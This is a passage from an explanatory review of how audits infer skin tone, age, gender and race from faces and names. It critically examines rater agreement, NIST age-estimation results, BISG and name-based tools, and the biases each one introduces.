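Barrett's team also ran an experiment with 165 raters, who marked a lower and an upper limit for each person's skin tone on a continuous scale. Raters agreed more with each other on portraits than on close-ups of skin without a whole face. They also tended to give narrower ranges when the scale ran from dark to light. The raters' own skin tone had no significant effect, but 78% of them were white, so the experiment was unlikely to detect one.

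Barrett and colleagues suggest that raters may agree more on portraits because they use cues about race in the face to judge skin tone. If so, the higher agreement is less reassuring for audits of face datasets.

#### Race changes the shade people see

The colorimeter study tested this directly by having 1,523 raters judge photographs of eight people, four Black and four white, whose skin colour Cook and colleagues had measured. At the same measured lightness, raters placed the white people about two steps lighter than the Black people on both the Monk scale and the new one. On the Monk scale, the gap was equivalent to almost 18 units of lightness. The brightness of the faces in the photographs couldn't explain the gap.

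Asian, Black, Hispanic and white raters all showed the effect. Black raters gave ratings about 0.3 steps lighter than white raters did, a small difference compared with the effect itself. A more diverse group of raters would therefore not fix the main problem, though it would help with regional differences and random disagreement.

Eight people are too few to estimate the size of the effect precisely. The published confidence intervals are narrow because there were so many raters, and they give little indication of how the results would differ for other faces. However, the self-ratings, which came from a much larger group, provide some support for the effect. White volunteers rated their own skin about 1.2 steps lighter on the Monk scale than Black volunteers with the same measured lightness rated theirs.

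Given these results, close agreement with Monk's labels doesn't guarantee that the labels match the person's actual skin colour. Monk and the annotators could all see the same Black person as darker than a colorimeter would suggest. That may be acceptable in an audit of perceived skin tone, since ordinary viewers probably see the person that way too, but it is a serious error for an engineer testing a camera or a pulse oximeter (a device that shines light through the skin to estimate blood oxygen).

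### Models trained on skin tone labels

A model trained on people's skin tone labels can learn to allow for lighting as they do, but it may also learn their biases.

General-purpose vision-language models did only moderately well on TrueSkin. Lu asked five fairly small open models to describe each person's skin tone in one word, then converted the answers into the six classes. The models matched the annotators' label for 40% to 49% of the images and often labelled intermediate tones as lighter.

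A classifier that Lu trained on TrueSkin reached 74%, but this probably overstates how well it would work in an audit. The dataset leaves out many hard cases because it includes only images on which at least four of the six annotators agreed. When Lu tried finer scales such as Monk's, fewer than 30% of the images reached a valid consensus. About three-quarters of the images also came from an image generator. Generated people have no skin to measure, so their "true" tone can only be the one annotators infer after allowing for the light in the picture.

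#### Skin Tone in the Wild

*Large-Scale Dataset and Benchmark for Skin Tone Classification in the Wild* (Matias, Costa and colleagues, 2026) introduces Skin Tone in the Wild, the largest open dataset with Monk labels that researchers may use to train models. The dataset contains 42,313 images of 3,564 people, drawn from seven sources. One expert assigned each person a single step on the scale, which applies to all of that person's photographs. Two more annotators labelled 1,000 of the people, 100 from each step, to measure agreement.

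All three annotators followed a ten-page protocol that prohibited inferring skin tone from race or lighting. On average, two annotators chose the same step for 38.8% of people and came within one step for 88%.

The paper also reports an intraclass correlation of 0.939, which it describes as excellent agreement. This measure compares how much the people being rated differ from each other with how much raters differ over the same person, and 1 means perfect agreement. The score is high partly because the sample has equal numbers of people at every step, so their skin tones vary widely. With the same amount of disagreement between raters, a dataset spread evenly over steps 2 to 4 would score about 0.55. Agreement could therefore look much worse in a typical face dataset, even if the annotators were just as careful.

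Matias and colleagues used the labels to train two kinds of model. The older kind measures colours in the skin pixels and passes them to a standard classifier. The newer one, SkinToneNet, is a neural network that takes the whole image as input. The table shows how often each predicted the correct step, and how often SkinToneNet came within one step.

| Test images | Colour-based, exact | SkinToneNet, exact | SkinToneNet, within one step |
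|---|---|---|---|
| New people from Skin Tone in the Wild | 34% | 43% | 87% |
| Schumann's 19 people | 14% | 36% | 86% |
| Casual Conversations v2 | 13% | 26% | 71% |

Guessing at random among ten steps gives 10%. The colour-based classifier does clearly better than that on people from its own dataset, but it is close to chance elsewhere. (The paper also gives it a within-one-step score of 11% on Casual Conversations v2, which is impossible because exact matches count too. At least one of its two figures there must be wrong.)

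SkinToneNet's 43% is slightly higher than the 38.8% agreement between human annotators, but this doesn't show that the model classifies skin tone better than they do. A single expert labelled both its training and test data, so reproducing that expert's labelling habits could raise its score. On Casual Conversations v2, which other people labelled, its prediction matched the labelled step for only about one person in four. Part of that drop must come from differences between the labellers, since even trained people who follow the same protocol usually choose different steps.

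#### Why some published scores are so high

Some earlier papers report 99% accuracy for skin tone classifiers. Matias and colleagues show how a flawed test can inflate such results. If researchers randomly divide photographs into a training set and a test set, photographs of the same person can end up in both. Every photograph of that person has the same label, so the model can label the test photographs correctly by recognising the face, without learning anything about skin tone.

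| Model | New photographs, familiar people | New people |
|---|---|---|
| Colour-based classifier | 89% | 17% |
| Neural network (DenseNet121) | 80% | 36% |

Both columns give accuracy averaged over the ten steps, for models trained on randomly divided photographs. An auditor who saw only the first column would choose the colour-based classifier, which is barely better than guessing on people it hasn't seen. Before trusting a published accuracy figure, an auditor should check that the researchers kept each person's photographs on one side of the split.

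### Which findings of the audit hold up

Matias and colleagues then ran SkinToneNet on eight widely used face datasets, including CelebA (photographs of celebrities), FairFace and FACET. They report that only FACET, FairFace and FERET (an older face recognition dataset) have a reasonable share of people in steps 3 to 5, and that none has a significant share in step 6 or above. They conclude that this undermines FACET and FairFace as tests of fairness.

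The finding that CelebA consists mostly of lighter-skinned people is fairly safe. Errors of one step would not turn a mostly dark dataset into a mostly light one, and a different method gives a similar result. Thong and colleagues measured lightness directly from the skin pixels of 30,000 CelebA portraits, without any model of skin tone. Using an L* of 60 as the threshold, they classed 74% as light and 26% as dark. But lighting affects this measurement, and the face in the earlier example would cross the threshold when someone drew the curtain. Bright celebrity photography could make both methods overestimate the share of lighter-skinned people, though probably not by enough to reverse the finding.

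SkinToneNet assigns the wrong skin tone step to more than half of the people even in its own test, so a claim that 12% of a dataset is in step 4 and 9% in step 5 would mean very little. Combining steps into broad groups helps, but the model can still put people near a boundary in the wrong group. Correcting the shares would require the model's error rates for each step on the dataset being measured.

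The claim that dark skin is nearly absent from every dataset needs more evidence, especially for FairFace. One of FairFace's seven roughly equal racial groups is Black, and raters in the colorimeter study placed all the photographs of Black people above about step 5 on average. If raters judged FairFace's faces similarly, they would probably put a noticeable share of them in step 6 or above. The model may be labelling many of these faces too light.

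Its training data may be the reason. Matias and colleagues could find only one open dataset with people in steps 7 to 10, CASIA-Face-Africa. A network that takes the whole image as input could learn to associate the dark steps with that dataset's cameras and backgrounds, and then fail to recognize dark skin in pictures that look different. The network does well on Schumann's 19 people, who span the full scale, which is some evidence against a complete failure of this kind. But 19 people in professional photographs are a small test, and the network does worse on the videos of Casual Conversations v2.

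The audit also has smaller problems. CelebA, FairFace and a third audited dataset, Labeled Faces in the Wild, also supplied training images. The model may have memorized some of the people in them, which could make its labels more accurate for these datasets than for the other five and distort comparisons between datasets. Many FACET images had no detectable face or no skin tone annotation, and the audit can't show what the missing people look like. The paper also mentions "tones 0 and 1", although the Monk scale starts at 1, so the paper's "tone 6" might be the seventh step.

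FACET already has Monk labels from human annotators. Although these labels have their own biases, they are a better starting point for challenging FACET's value as a fairness test than a model trained elsewhere. Human labels do support the broader concern that web photographs skew towards lighter skin. Schumann's annotators rated 86,809 faces from Open Images, a large collection of web photographs, and their ratings leaned strongly towards lighter skin.

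### Why skin tone can't stand in for race

Matias and colleagues note that people in FairFace's "Latino" category range from step 1 to step 10 of the Monk scale. An audit that sorted people by skin tone would spread them across every group, and no finding about light or dark skin would describe how a system treats Latinos.

Skin tone and race labels are more closely linked at the dark end of the scale. In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026), a race classifier labelled most generated faces with an L* below 40 as Black. This doesn't mean that most Black people have an L* below 40. An auditor who used that threshold to count Black people would miss those with lighter skin, and could mistake a shortage of very dark skin for a shortage of Black people.

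Some researchers use categories that conflate skin tone with race. Barrett and colleagues found four papers that used racial terms as skin tone labels, including one whose three categories were "Caucasians", "Yellows" and "Blacks". In the TrueSkin test, the conversion table counted the answer "Black" as dark skin and "Caucasian" as light skin, so a model could score a point for skin tone by naming a race.

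Even with careful wording, race still affects the shade that raters choose. Raters might put a Black person at step 6 and a white person at step 4 even if their skin has exactly the same measured lightness. An audit of a camera that compares steps 1 to 5 with steps 6 to 10 would then place them in different groups. If the camera worked worse for the "darker" group, the cause might be some other feature that differs between the groups, such as hair or face shape. A colorimeter would put the two people in the same group, but it can only be used on someone who is physically present.

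## Age labels from faces

Age is easier to check than gender or skin tone, because an auditor can calculate it from a birth date and the date of the photograph. In recent tests, the best tools were still wrong by two to three years on average. That is a small error for one photograph, but it can noticeably change the number of people an auditor counts as over 60, especially if a tool underestimates the ages of a whole group.

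### Age in years and apparent age

Age in years is the time since a person was born, and apparent age is how old the person looks to others. Most annotators judged Robin, the 43-year-old in the earlier example, to be between 30 and 39, so Robin's apparent age is lower than Robin's age in years.

A model trained on photographs of people with known birth dates learns to predict actual age, while one trained on observers' guesses learns to predict apparent age, including any mistakes the observers share. FairFace predicts apparent age because crowdworkers supplied its age labels.

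A model trained on birth dates still estimates age only from appearance. At best it learns the typical age of people who look a certain way, so it will tend to be wrong about anyone who looks old or young for their age. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran age estimation algorithms on nearly 2,000 self-portraits by the artist Noah Kalina, who has photographed himself daily since 2000. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, report that all six algorithms in the first round overestimated Kalina's age, by around five years. They could not tell whether Kalina looks older than he is or the algorithms were reacting to something outside the face. The estimates also jumped from day to day.

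### Numbers, bands and average error

Some tools estimate age as a number, such as 43.6. This is called regression, and training adjusts the network to bring its estimates as close as possible to the labels. Other tools sort faces into bands, such as 40 to 49, and return a probability for each band. With bands, mistaking a 59-year-old for 60 counts as an error, but mistaking a 41-year-old for 49 does not.

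The usual measure for numbers is mean absolute error, the average distance between estimated and true age over *n* people:

MAE = (1/*n*) Σ |estimated age − true age|

Mean absolute error leaves out the sign of each error, so a tool that is four years too high for half the people and four years too low for the rest has the same mean absolute error as a tool that is four years too low for everyone. The average of the signed errors, called the bias, is 0 for the first tool and −4 years for the second.

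Bias matters most near a cut-off. Suppose a tool's errors follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 3 years and no bias. To put someone who has just turned 20 below 18, it has to be more than 2 years too low, which is 0.67 standard deviations. That happens for about 25% of them:

Φ((18 − 20) / 3) = Φ(−0.67) = 0.25

Here Φ(*z*) is the share of a normal curve that lies below *z*. Now suppose the tool makes another group look 1.5 years too young on average. Estimates for 20-year-olds in that group centre on 18.5, and the share below 18 rises to about 43%:

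Φ((18 − 18.5) / 3) = Φ(−0.17) = 0.43

The mean absolute error rises only from 2.4 to 2.7 years. An auditor who compared the groups on that measure alone would think the tool worked almost equally well for both.

### What NIST found

NIST tests algorithms that developers submit, using around eleven million photographs from visa applications made in Mexico, US arrests, US border crossings and US immigration offices. It adds new algorithms as they arrive, and the August 2025 edition of the report covers 33. The table gives the mean absolute error in years for people aged 18 to 24, using each developer's latest entry in that edition. The lowest figure in each column is also the lowest among all 33 algorithms.

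| Developer | Arrests | Immigration offices | Border crossings | Visas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innovatrics | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Regula | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Cognitec | 2.4 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| Idemia | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Yoti | 2.4 | 3.3 | 4.3 | 3.1 |
| Brno University of Technology | 2.8 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 10.5 |

The error measured on one kind of photograph can be a poor predictor of the error on another, as the last row shows. Picture quality explains some of the variation. Algorithms generally did worse on the border photographs, which come from webcams, than on office photographs of the same people. Some tools also return no estimate for some difficult pictures. Jumio's algorithm returned none for 4.3% of the border photographs of 18- to 24-year-olds.

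Errors are much smaller for young children, presumably because their faces change quickly. The most accurate algorithm was off by about four months for babies under one, compared with 3.5 years for 30-year-olds. Errors also tend to be larger for women. *Explaining facial age estimation* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in the first round this was true for every algorithm, set of photographs and age band.

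#### Age checks

Online age checks are now the largest use of these tools. In January 2025 Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, listed facial age estimation among the methods that can be highly effective under the Online Safety Act. Websites usually allow for errors by setting a challenge age above the legal limit. If the limit is 18 and the challenge age is 25, anyone estimated to be under 25 has to prove their age another way, such as with an identity document.

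NIST therefore measures how often an algorithm estimates that underage people are 25 or older. On the immigration office photographs, Regula's algorithm did this for 0.1% of 14-year-olds and 2.4% of 17-year-olds. Raising the challenge age to 28 cut the figure for 17-year-olds to 0.5% but increased the share of adults who would need a second check from 13% to 19%. NIST sets no minimum accuracy because requirements differ by use.

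These results also suggest that the normal curve in the earlier example makes real tools look more accurate than they are. If Regula's errors followed an unbiased normal curve with a mean absolute error of 2.2 years, about 5% of 20-year-olds would get an estimate of 25 or more. NIST measured 12%. Part of the difference may come from NIST giving six regions of birth equal weight in that figure. The rest must come from unusually large errors or a tendency to overestimate at that age.

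#### Differences by sex and region of birth

NIST uses region of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity and does not try to infer skin tone. The table shows the percentage of 17-year-olds in each group whose estimated age was 25 or more, again based on immigration office photographs.

| Developer | Girls, East Africa | Girls, East Asia | Girls, Eastern Europe | Boys, East Africa | Boys, East Asia | Boys, Eastern Europe |
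|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Regula | 7 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Innovatrics | 17 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Dermalog | 11 | 29 | 31 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| Neurotechnology, first entry | 39 | 24 | 12 | 76 | 36 | 6 |
| Neurotechnology, second entry | 8 | 26 | 14 | 12 | 37 | 6 |

For ages 14 to 17, 30 of the 33 algorithms made this mistake more often for girls than for boys. The comparison is slightly rough because the girls and boys in the photographs may differ in age, and 17-year-olds are much easier to mistake for adults than 14-year-olds. But the table, which covers only 17-year-olds, mostly shows the same pattern.

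No region has the highest error for every tool. Innovatrics did worst on girls born in East Africa, and Dermalog on girls born in Eastern Europe and East Asia. Neurotechnology's second entry reduced the error for East African boys from 76% to 12% but did not reduce it for East Asian boys. An auditor can't assume that a tool's errors resemble those of another tool or even its own previous version.

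The figures also go out of date quickly. By May 2026, Dermalog had the lowest error rate (1.7%) at a challenge age of 25, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*.

#### Why the ranking changes with the use

In the August 2025 results for immigration office photographs, Idemia had a larger mean absolute error (2.6 years) than Regula (2.2) or Innovatrics (2.3). But it estimated only 1.9% of 17-year-olds to be 25 or older, compared with 2.4% for Regula and 4.8% for Innovatrics. It would also have sent slightly more adults for a second check than the other two. Idemia probably tends to give lower estimates for people near the threshold, which would explain both results. That may suit a website that has to keep children out, but it is a bias for an auditor who wants to count age groups.

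The ranking also depends on the age group. Biometric Update's *Latest NIST age estimation test shows gains by Cognitec, Idemia, Innovatrics, Yoti* reported that Yoti had the lowest mean absolute error for ages 13 to 16 after NIST's July 2025 update. For 18- to 24-year-olds in immigration office photographs, Yoti's error was about a year larger than the leader's. By March 2026, another vendor, ROC (2026), was advertising first place for ages 13 to 16. An auditor cannot use these rankings to determine which tool is best at recognising people over 60.

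### Counting people over 60

An auditor counting people in photographs cannot ask for an identity document when an age estimate is borderline, as a website can, so every error near the edge of an age band affects the result.

Suppose 2,000 of the auditor's 10,000 photographs, or 20%, show people over 60, and there are about 150 people for each year of age around 60. If the tool's errors are random, it wrongly places about as many people above 60 as below it, and the count stays about right. If the tool also underestimates everyone's age by 1.5 years, the count falls by 150 × 1.5 = 225 people, and the auditor would report 17.75%. With a bias of five years, the figure would be 12.5%.

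If half the photographs show women and the 1.5-year bias affects only them, the auditor will find that 17.75% of women and 20% of men are over 60, although the true shares are equal. The sampling margin for a difference between two groups of 5,000 is about 1.5 points, so this 2.25-point gap would be statistically significant in a standard test.

Random errors in age labels cancel only if ages are evenly spread around the cut-off. Many collections have fewer people at each older age, so with a cut-off of 60, more people in their late fifties are labelled as over 60 than people in their early sixties are labelled as under it. If each year of age has 10% fewer people than the one before, and the errors have a standard deviation of 3 years and no bias, the count of people over 60 would be about 5% too high.

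Vision-language models can have much larger errors. The four that Elobaid tested on Casual Conversations came within five years of the true age for 33% to 63% of people. NIST reported 67% for the best algorithm of 2014, though on more standardised photographs.

In one of Elobaid's two tests, all six age groups were about the same size, so people aged 70 or over made up about 17% of the total. Qwen 2.5 Omni placed 2% of people in that group, Gemini 2.5 Flash 4% and Gemma 3n 6.5%. An auditor who relied on any of these models would have greatly underestimated the share of old people.

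The models also tend to give round numbers. Qwen estimated exactly 60 for 65% of the people aged 70 or over. An audit that used the band "60 and over" would count these people as old, but one that used "over 60" would miss them all. Auditors should check the distribution of estimates before choosing a band, and avoid placing a boundary on a number the model gives often. Known error rates can also help correct a count, but they have to come from people near the cut-off rather than from an average over all ages.

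### Perceived age in online images

An audit of what viewers see needs apparent age rather than actual age. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) is such an audit, covering 657,035 images from Google Images searches for 3,495 social categories, such as "doctor" and "neighbour". Software cropped the faces, and three US-based coders gave each one a gender and one of seven age bands. The study used the majority answer for gender and the average band for age. Coders chose "non-binary" in 2% of cases, but the researchers excluded those answers and collected new ones until every face had three labels of "male" or "female".

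Women looked younger than men by 0.37 of a band in ordinary searches and by 0.71 in images from Wikipedia. These figures can't be converted directly into years, because one band covers ages 18 to 24 and another 35 to 54. The bands also have a boundary at 55 but none at 60, so the data can't show how many people look over 60.

#### Checking the gap against known ages

The gap could have come from the coders, if they tend to guess too low for women. Guilbeault and colleagues therefore turned to photographs of celebrities, whose ages they could work out from public birth dates and the dates of the pictures. Women were 6.5 years younger than men on the film site IMDb and 3.3 years younger on Wikipedia. In a third set, of celebrities in Google Images, the difference was 5.4 years. (The paper's text treats the ages in this set as known, but a figure caption attributes them to software.)

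These results show that the age gap in online images does not exist only in observers' minds. They don't show how accurate the coders were, because the coders didn't label the celebrity photographs. Celebrities are also an unusual group, and Guilbeault and colleagues suggest that hiring biases and the objectification of women in entertainment may help explain the gap among them.

The direction of the finding is still well supported. The same direction appears in labels from human coders, in known ages and in the output of age classifiers, across several websites. The size of the effect is much less certain, and the celebrity figures differ by a factor of two.

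#### Do the pictures change what people believe?

In an experiment with 459 people, some participants searched Google for pictures of occupations and others for unrelated things such as apples. Everyone then estimated the average age of people in various occupations. For the same occupation, those who had picked an image of a woman gave estimates 5.5 years lower than those who had picked an image of a man.

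That figure overstates the effect of the pictures, since participants chose the images themselves and may have chosen ones that fitted their beliefs. People who had searched for unrelated things also gave ages about 2.2 years lower for occupations they thought of as mostly female. Searching for pictures of the occupations widened this gap by about 0.8 years, which is a better estimate of the pictures' effect.

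#### Comparing perceived ages with the census

The study supports its claim that online images distort reality by comparing them with US census data, which show no clear age difference between women and men across the workforce. In production and service industries, women were older than men in every census year examined, but men looked older in the Google images.

This comparison is between perceived ages and actual ages. If the coders guessed two years too low for women and correctly for men, there would be a gap even if the people pictured matched the workforce exactly in age. Guilbeault and colleagues adjusted for the coders' own demographics, but that can't remove a bias that all coders share, like the one Cook and colleagues found in skin tone ratings. The same coders could have guessed the ages of the celebrities with known birth dates. The difference between their errors for women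 and for men would have shown how much of the gap came from perception.

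## Gender and race labels from names

Many audits use lists of authors, customers or voters that include names but no pictures. Names carry some information about gender and race because both usually influence what parents name a child. Gender labels are very accurate for names given almost always to one gender, but much less accurate for names that women and men share, including many Chinese names written in Latin letters. Race labels often misclassify Black Americans as white.

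### Counting who bears a first name

The simplest tools look up a first name in a reference list and report what share of people with that name are women. If 77% of the people called Leslie in the list are women, a new Leslie gets a label probability of 0.77 for "woman". The hard label is then "woman" for every Leslie, which is wrong for the other 23%. The example comes from *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition* (Lockhart, King and Munsch, 2023), which compared labels like these with people's own answers.

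The gender assigned to a name depends on the list of names used. The popular "gender" package for the programming language R relies on US Social Security records of baby names. Genderize.io, a commercial service, collects names from online sources in many countries. Andrea is usually a woman in the United States and a man in Italy, so the two tools can label the name differently. Van Buskirk, Clauset and Larremore (2023), in *An Open-Source Cultural Consensus Approach to Name-Based Gender Classification*, combined 36 public sources from over 150 countries. In their data, labeling every Leslie with the name's more common gender would be wrong for 42% of them.

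A list that accurately gives the share of women with each name in one population can be wrong for another. Women make up 56% of the American Sociological Association, but 83% of its section on sex and gender and 33% of its section on mathematical sociology. A list based on all sociologists would therefore underestimate the chance that a Leslie in the sex and gender section is a woman.

Van Buskirk and colleagues tested their method of inferring gender from names on three sets of researchers, of whom 76% to 88% had common, strongly gendered names such as Fatima or Jose. The labels matched the reference gender for about 99% of these people, but for about 70% of those whose names are weakly gendered everywhere, such as Kim. Overall agreement was around 96%. However, the reference labels in two of the sets came mostly from people looking at photographs and websites, and the third set left out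 everyone who had not answered "male" or "female".

### Combining a surname with a place

Surnames say little about gender in most of these datasets, but they can indicate race. The US Census Bureau publishes a table with the racial mix of 162,253 surnames, which covers about 90% of the population. Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) combines this table with the person's place of residence:

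P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race)

The first factor is the share of the surname's bearers who belong to a racial group. The second is the share of that group's members who live in the area. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The tool multiplies the two factors for each group, then scales the results so they add up to 1.

Suppose that half the people with a surname are Black and half are white. A person with that surname lives in an area with 0.04% of the country's Black population and 0.01% of its white population.

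| Group | Share of surname's bearers | Share of group living in the area | Product | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 50% | 0.04% | 0.020% | 80% |
| White | 50% | 0.01% | 0.005% | 20% |

Based on the surname alone, the two labels are equally likely. Adding the area raises the probability of the label "Black" to 80%, because the area holds four times as large a share of the Black population as of the white population.

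Black people would make up only about 43% of the area's Black and white residents, not 80%, because the country has more white people than Black people. This estimate uses the 2010 Census figures in *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches* (Kozlowski, Murray and colleagues, 2022), which put the national population at 12.4% Black and 66.1% white. Multiplying the surname's shares by this local mix instead would be a mistake, because the surname's shares already reflect the larger white population and the local mix would count it a second time. The mistake would give the person a 43% probability of being Black and change the hard label to "white".

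BISG assumes that surname and place are unrelated within a racial group, which is only roughly true. Vietnamese and Indian Americans both count as Asian, for example, but they have different surnames and may live in different neighbourhoods. Even so, *Who Gets Counted?* (Pipal, Wack and Vogel, 2026) found that adding the voter's neighbourhood raised accuracy from 64% to 74% among North Carolina voters.

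First names could add information, but the Census table doesn't include them. *Demographic aspects of first names* (Tzioumis, 2018) provides a first-name table, which Kozlowski and colleagues trace to mortgage applications. White people make up 83% of that table but 66% of the Census surname data, so an auditor who uses the first-name table without adjustment will label too many people white.

### Reading letters and asking language models

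A lookup table can't label a name it doesn't contain. Some race tools instead use a neural network that processes a name one letter at a time and updates a running summary after each letter. The network learns from voter files which letter patterns are common in each group. For example, it might learn that names ending in "-ez" are often Hispanic and apply this to a surname that wasn't in its training data.

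Such a network labels every name, even names unlike any in its training data. One of these tools, rethnicity, was trained on US voters' names. It labeled 74% of the North Carolina voters correctly but agreed with a human coder on only about 62% of authors cited in political science journals, a group whose names come from many countries.

A service that labels every name may also be guessing at some of them. Van Buskirk and colleagues sent NamSor, a commercial gender service, the names that none of their 36 sources contained. It labelled them all and matched the reference gender for 72% to 77% of the people. Labelling everyone male would have been about as accurate on two of the three datasets.

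A language model receives a name, often with a country, and a request to choose a category. Its training text includes names from all over the world, so a single model can cover many naming traditions. It can also answer "unknown", and how often it does so depends heavily on the wording of the request. Pipal and colleagues tried four prompts on 200 Chinese given names. When asked simply for the likely gender, Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled 8% of the names, and about 94% of those labels were correct. When asked which gender the name was more commonly associated with, it labelled all 200, and about 55% of the labels were correct. The prompt can therefore matter as much as the choice of tool, so an audit that names only the model is incomplete.

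### What 19,924 scholars said about themselves

Lockhart and colleagues emailed a survey to the 139,882 addresses they found for authors of articles in sociology, economics and communication journals. About 14% (19,924 people) took part. The researchers ran the authors' published names through four gender tools and four race tools, and compared the labels with the survey answers.

Genderize.io, the most popular tool, had an overall error rate of 4.6% for gender, and the best tool had a rate of 4.4%. The table shows Genderize.io's errors by group. Lockhart and colleagues report that women received the wrong label 3.5 times as often as men. The table's figures for all men and all women are calculated from that ratio and the overall rate.

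| Group | Wrong gender label |
|---|---|
| Men | about 2% |
| Women | about 6.5% |
| Chinese men | 13% |
| Chinese women | 43% |
| Transgender people | 57% |
| Non-binary people | 100% |

Like the two-category face classifiers, the tools mislabelled every non-binary person (139 people according to the text, 150 according to a figure). This explains most of the errors for transgender people, since 92% of those mislabelled were also non-binary. The tools mislabelled 8% of transgender men, while the face classifiers in the Instagram test described earlier mislabelled about 30%. The two samples are very different and the survey included few trans men, but it is plausible that names work better than faces for this group, because people can choose a name that matches their identity.

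Pipal and colleagues report that Genderize.io had a lower error rate for Chinese women than the other tools, whose rates went as high as 76%. Women made up 76% of the Chinese people with a wrong label and 88% of the Vietnamese, but only 46% of the Japanese, so an auditor can't correct the count of women by adding the same percentage for every nationality.

The overall error rate is uncertain because only 14% of people responded, and those who dislike being labelled may have been more or less willing to answer. The rate would also be higher in a field with more Chinese authors. Lockhart and colleagues expect the rates within groups to carry over better, which seems reasonable because the errors come from the names themselves. The rates also exclude everyone for whom the tool returned no label.

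#### Race labels

The race tools did much worse, with accuracy ranging from 47% to 86%, even though the scoring was generous. The best tool, predictrace, makes separate predictions from the first name and the surname. The study counted the result as correct if either prediction matched any category the person had chosen.

Predictrace was wrong for fewer than 10% of white, Chinese, Korean and Vietnamese scholars. Its error rates were between 55% and 80% for Black, Filipino, and Middle Eastern and North African scholars, and for those who described their race as "other". The overall error rate is as low as 14% mainly because most of the sample was white.

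These results don't fully test BISG. One of the four tools can use a person's place of residence, but the publication database didn't include this information. Auditors who have addresses should expect better labels for Black Americans than these results show.

Errors also varied within racial groups. Among both Black and Indian scholars, the error rate differed between those who had a parent with a PhD and those whose parents had not gone to college. The difference was in opposite directions for the two groups, but the paper is inconsistent about which Black scholars the tool mislabelled more often. Either way, correcting for the average error among Black scholars would still leave errors that vary with family background.

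A study of how employers or reviewers react to a name needs data on the race that readers perceive, rather than self-reported race, and readers don't fully agree on it. *Validated names for experimental studies on race and ethnicity* tested 600 names. Lakisha Jackson was most often read as Black, at 89%, and Thomas Wagner was most often read as white, at 93%. Even in an experiment that uses the clearest names, some readers will miss the intended signal.

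### Why a strict cut-off makes the count worse

Researchers often handle uncertain labels by keeping only those assigned with high confidence. Kozlowski and colleagues examined how this affects counts by race, using 1.6 million US-based first authors of scientific articles. The table shows the racial mix of three surnames in the Census data.

| Surname | People | Black | White | Asian | Hispanic |
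|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | 177,386 | 91.6% | 5.4% | 0.3% | 2.7% |
| Lee | 693,023 | 16.9% | 37.3% | 43.8% | 2.0% |
| Rodriguez | 1,094,924 | 0.5% | 4.8% | 0.6% | 94.1% |

A 90% cut-off labels every Rodriguez as Hispanic and every Washington as Black, and excludes every Lee. It therefore leaves out about 117,000 Black Americans named Lee, while keeping about 162,000 named Washington. Few surnames are as distinctively Black as Washington. Black and white Americans still share many surnames because enslavers gave their own to many of the people they enslaved.

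All seven ways of applying the 90% cut-off severely undercounted Black authors, and most overcounted white ones. Kozlowski and colleagues recommend counting fractions instead of giving each author a single label, so that each author named Lee adds 0.438 to the Asian total, 0.169 to the Black total, and so on.

The scientists had not reported their race, so the study measured the undercount against this fractional count. That count is biased too, because it assumes that scientists called Lee have the same racial mix as all Americans called Lee. If Black people make up a smaller share of scientists than of the population, the count probably overstates the number of Black scientists, and the real undercount may be smaller than measured. This bias is unlikely to reverse the finding, though, because the cut-off removes most of the surnames that Black Americans have.

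The Census table omits rare surnames, including those of the first authors of about 774,000 articles. Many of these authors are probably recent immigrants, and Asian researchers in the United States are especially likely to hold temporary visas. Excluding these authors would therefore undercount Asian authors.

Always assigning the most likely label, with no cut-off, doesn't solve the problem either. *Addressing discretization-induced bias in demographic prediction* (Dong, Schein and colleagues, 2025) studied a commercial file of North Carolina voters labeled this way. The file listed about 28% fewer voters as Black than had identified themselves as Black. Roughly two-fifths of the shortfall came from turning probabilities into single labels, and the rest from errors in the probabilities themselves.

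#### Fare cards in Washington

Gender labels have the same problem with cut-offs. Abdelhalim, Shuman and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Mobility of Care Travel Behavior From Transit Smart Fare Card Data*, wanted to know whether women make more of the trips that involve caring for others, such as taking a child to daycare. Washington's transit agency had first names but no genders for 1.9 million registered fare cards. The researchers looked up the names in Genderize.io, then looked up the rest in US baby name records. Together, the two sources labelled about 97% of the cards.

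The agency had also surveyed some of its registered customers about their gender and race. The inferred gender was right for 94% of them.

| Self-reported race | Women, wrong label | Men, wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| White | 7.4% | 3.0% |
| Black | 10.5% | 6.6% |
| Asian | 14.6% | 6.4% |
| Other | 5.2% | 4.5% |

Some of these groups are small. The figure for Asian women comes from 19 errors among 130 people, so the true rate could easily be 9% or 20%. The overall difference between women (8.2%) and men (3.6%) is much more certain, and it is consistent with the survey of scholars.

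Abdelhalim and colleagues considered keeping only names that Genderize.io labelled with more than 90% confidence. They found that its confidence scores were lower for women's names and those of Black and Asian riders. The cut-off would have made the remaining labels more accurate but removed more women and riders of colour from the data. They therefore assigned every name its more likely gender, however narrow the margin. The paper doesn't report how many riders the cut-off would have excluded.

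Keeping everyone also introduces error. In the survey, 52% of the people in the table were women, but the inferred labels would have put the figure at 50%, because the tool mislabelled more women as men than men as women. Among the 1.9 million registered cards, 48% of those with a label had a woman's name, although the agency's surveys suggest that 55% of its customers are women. Abdelhalim and colleagues attribute the difference to who registers a card, since many registered riders get a travel subsidy through a full-time job. That is probably the main reason, but mislabelled women may account for a couple of percentage points.

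### Names that lose their gender in Latin letters

The Chinese name 张伟 is usually a man's, and 张薇 is usually a woman's. The second characters differ in meaning and tone, but both names become "Zhang Wei" in an English-language journal, so a tool that receives only the Latin letters can't distinguish them. Spanish names keep most of their gender cues, and there were relatively few errors for Hispanic scholars in the survey by Lockhart and colleagues.

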